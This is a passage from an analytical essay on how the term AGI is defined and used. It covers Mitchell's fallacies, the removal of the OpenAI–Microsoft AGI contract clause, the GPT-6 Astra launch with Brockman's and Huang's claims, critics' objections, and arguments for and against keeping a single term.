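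The launch of Astra is an example. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a legal AI company, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", according to Live Science. His evidence was that it pointed out unsupported assumptions and turned gaps into drafting positions. That evidence is about the finished work, but his phrase describes a process, so a reader goes from thinking that Astra's results match a lawyer's to thinking that its process does too. OpenAI also promises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers. A customer can check speed and accuracy from the output but has to infer judgement, which is a mental ability.

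Wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies in Mitchell's paper. Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Of the four, this one probably contributes most to treating the two notions of AGI as one, because it makes success at difficult professional work seem to guarantee success at anything simpler. Someone who assumes this would expect a machine that can do a tax lawyer's job to be able to follow a children's story or remember a name. Mitchell also criticises the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and that the body plays no essential part. Forecasts such as Cotra's, which use the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, depend on something like this belief.

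The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that every improvement in a narrow system is a step towards AGI. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. This part of the paper is less convincing today than the rest. Mitchell wrote it before ChatGPT, and developers have since gone from building programs that completed sentences to building agents that attempt thousands of kinds of task, largely by extending the same methods.

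The paper analyses examples and does not report experiments, so it shows that mental words and exaggerated conclusions often occur together, but not that the words cause the conclusions. Mitchell still thinks the words have some influence. She told Scientific American that at the 1956 workshop where the field began, some researchers had wanted to call it "complex information processing". It is impossible to say whether people would have expected less of the field under that name.

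### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was much too vague to settle a question worth so much money.

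The companies apparently tried to solve this by setting a profit threshold. In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the more familiar requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

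The profit condition could delay AGI for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. Suppose three companies developed systems that could do every office job, then competed on price until none of them earned much. Most work could be automated, and the machines might even think as people do, but OpenAI would not meet the profit condition for AGI. Halperin considers weak profits a real possibility and compares the AI companies to Uber and Lyft, which make money but much less than Google or Apple.

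The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement on 27 February 2026 confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying a declaration were still unchanged.

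Two months later they stopped tying the payments to AGI. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms that day. Neither company said outright in its announcement that the AGI clause had gone. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Brockman later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

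Before the amendment, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to a panel, with the payments and Microsoft's rights at stake. Afterwards, an executive could make the same claim at a press briefing without affecting the payments. The amendment removed a reason for caution, but that doesn't show why anyone spoke. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and the Astra launch, and calls this a sequence rather than a motive.

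### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with the words quoted in the headline. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

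Brockman's main evidence concerned work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he connected the AGI era with computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as an employee does. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once expected. Journalists supplied the definition of AGI themselves, and two articles on the same briefing described rather different achievements. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explained the claim with the sentence in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another of OpenAI's phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans".

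Only days before, Sam Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He had already told CNBC in the summer of 2025 that it was "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman and Brockman don't quite contradict each other, because a poorly defined term can still be useful for marketing.

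If Brockman meant the charter's definition, the natural evidence would have been GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials, and Tech Trenches could not find it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Earlier models already did well on GDPval, so OpenAI may simply have preferred harder tests. It did publish results for other tests of office work, including AutomationBench, where the score rose from 13.3% to 41.4%, and *Agents' Last Exam*, where Astra scored 59.3%. These are large gains, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most work.

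Evidence from outside OpenAI makes the omission more awkward. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Astra was also far better than its predecessor at learning unfamiliar games. In a single launch, scores rose on a measure close to cognition and fell on a measure close to paid work.

On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more chips in the same message. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. According to Business Today, he also objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the declaration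 an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Brockman shared Huang's message and added that the AGI era was beginning whether one counted from this model, the last one or the next one.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says ‘We've achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) covers an interview that March in which Huang made the same announcement. According to Roytburg, Huang defined AGI in that interview as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His September message omitted this definition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that an AI-built company of that size was still hypothetical.

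A stake in the answer doesn't make a claim false, and Marcus has a stake too. He has bet on a list of ten things AI would have to do to count as AGI, which he drew up with former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. He says Astra can do one or two of them. The list is supposed to describe what a well-educated adult can do. It includes laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, but also writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which very few of them could do.

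The other objections mostly concern one notion or the other. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a strong point against the claim that Astra has equal range, but it has little force against a claim about paid work with spreadsheets and forms, which may not require those things. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to the economic definition because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She argues that the definition therefore favours productivity over care or ethical judgement, and asks why economic value should be the threshold for general intelligence. She concludes that nobody can show Astra to be AGI without a more stable definition and a way to measure it.

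### The case for keeping one term

Using a single term nevertheless has some justification, because many decisions depend only on effects. A government that pays unemployment benefit needs to know how many people have lost their jobs, but its budget doesn't depend on whether the machines that replaced them understand anything. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said of language models in Science News, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent." His remark supports looking at effects, but it also supports dropping the word AGI.

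The argument works less well for policies that have to prepare for what comes next. Suppose that AI takes over most bookkeeping by 2030. A bookkeeper who retrains for a job with little training data may keep it for years if developers automated bookkeeping with a model trained specifically for it. But if they used a machine that learns any job as quickly as a person, it might take over the new job before the bookkeeper finishes retraining. The number of unemployed bookkeepers in 2030 could be the same in both cases. A law that applies to "AGI" without defining it has a similar problem, because a collection of specialised programs that does most office work would be covered on one reading and exempt on the other. Pei Wang of Temple University told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible".

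A better argument for one term is that a system able to do all work would probably have most human abilities. It would have to handle clients, remember what they wanted and learn occupations that didn't exist when it was trained. This seems right for forecasts of full automation, where using one term does little harm as long as nobody concludes that the machine also thinks the way humans do. But OpenAI's definition requires only "most" work. In the economy of 100 workers, machines that did all the office jobs and none of the care jobs counted as AGI when work was measured by wages, even though they could have lacked any ability that only the care workers needed.

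Defenders of an economic standard also complain that critics change a cognitive standard whenever a machine is about to meet it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, makes this complaint about Marcus and argues that several of his ten requirements describe superintelligence. The requirement to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay supports that argument. There are also older examples of critics changing the standard, such as chess.

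However, an economic standard is no harder to change. It shifts when wages do, and companies can also revise it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they replaced a profit threshold with a panel of experts. Hendrycks and colleagues published their ten abilities and the points for each in 2025, so anyone can check whether a later critic is asking for more than they did. Nobody can check Huang's September declaration in this way, because he had dropped his $1 billion test without replacing it.
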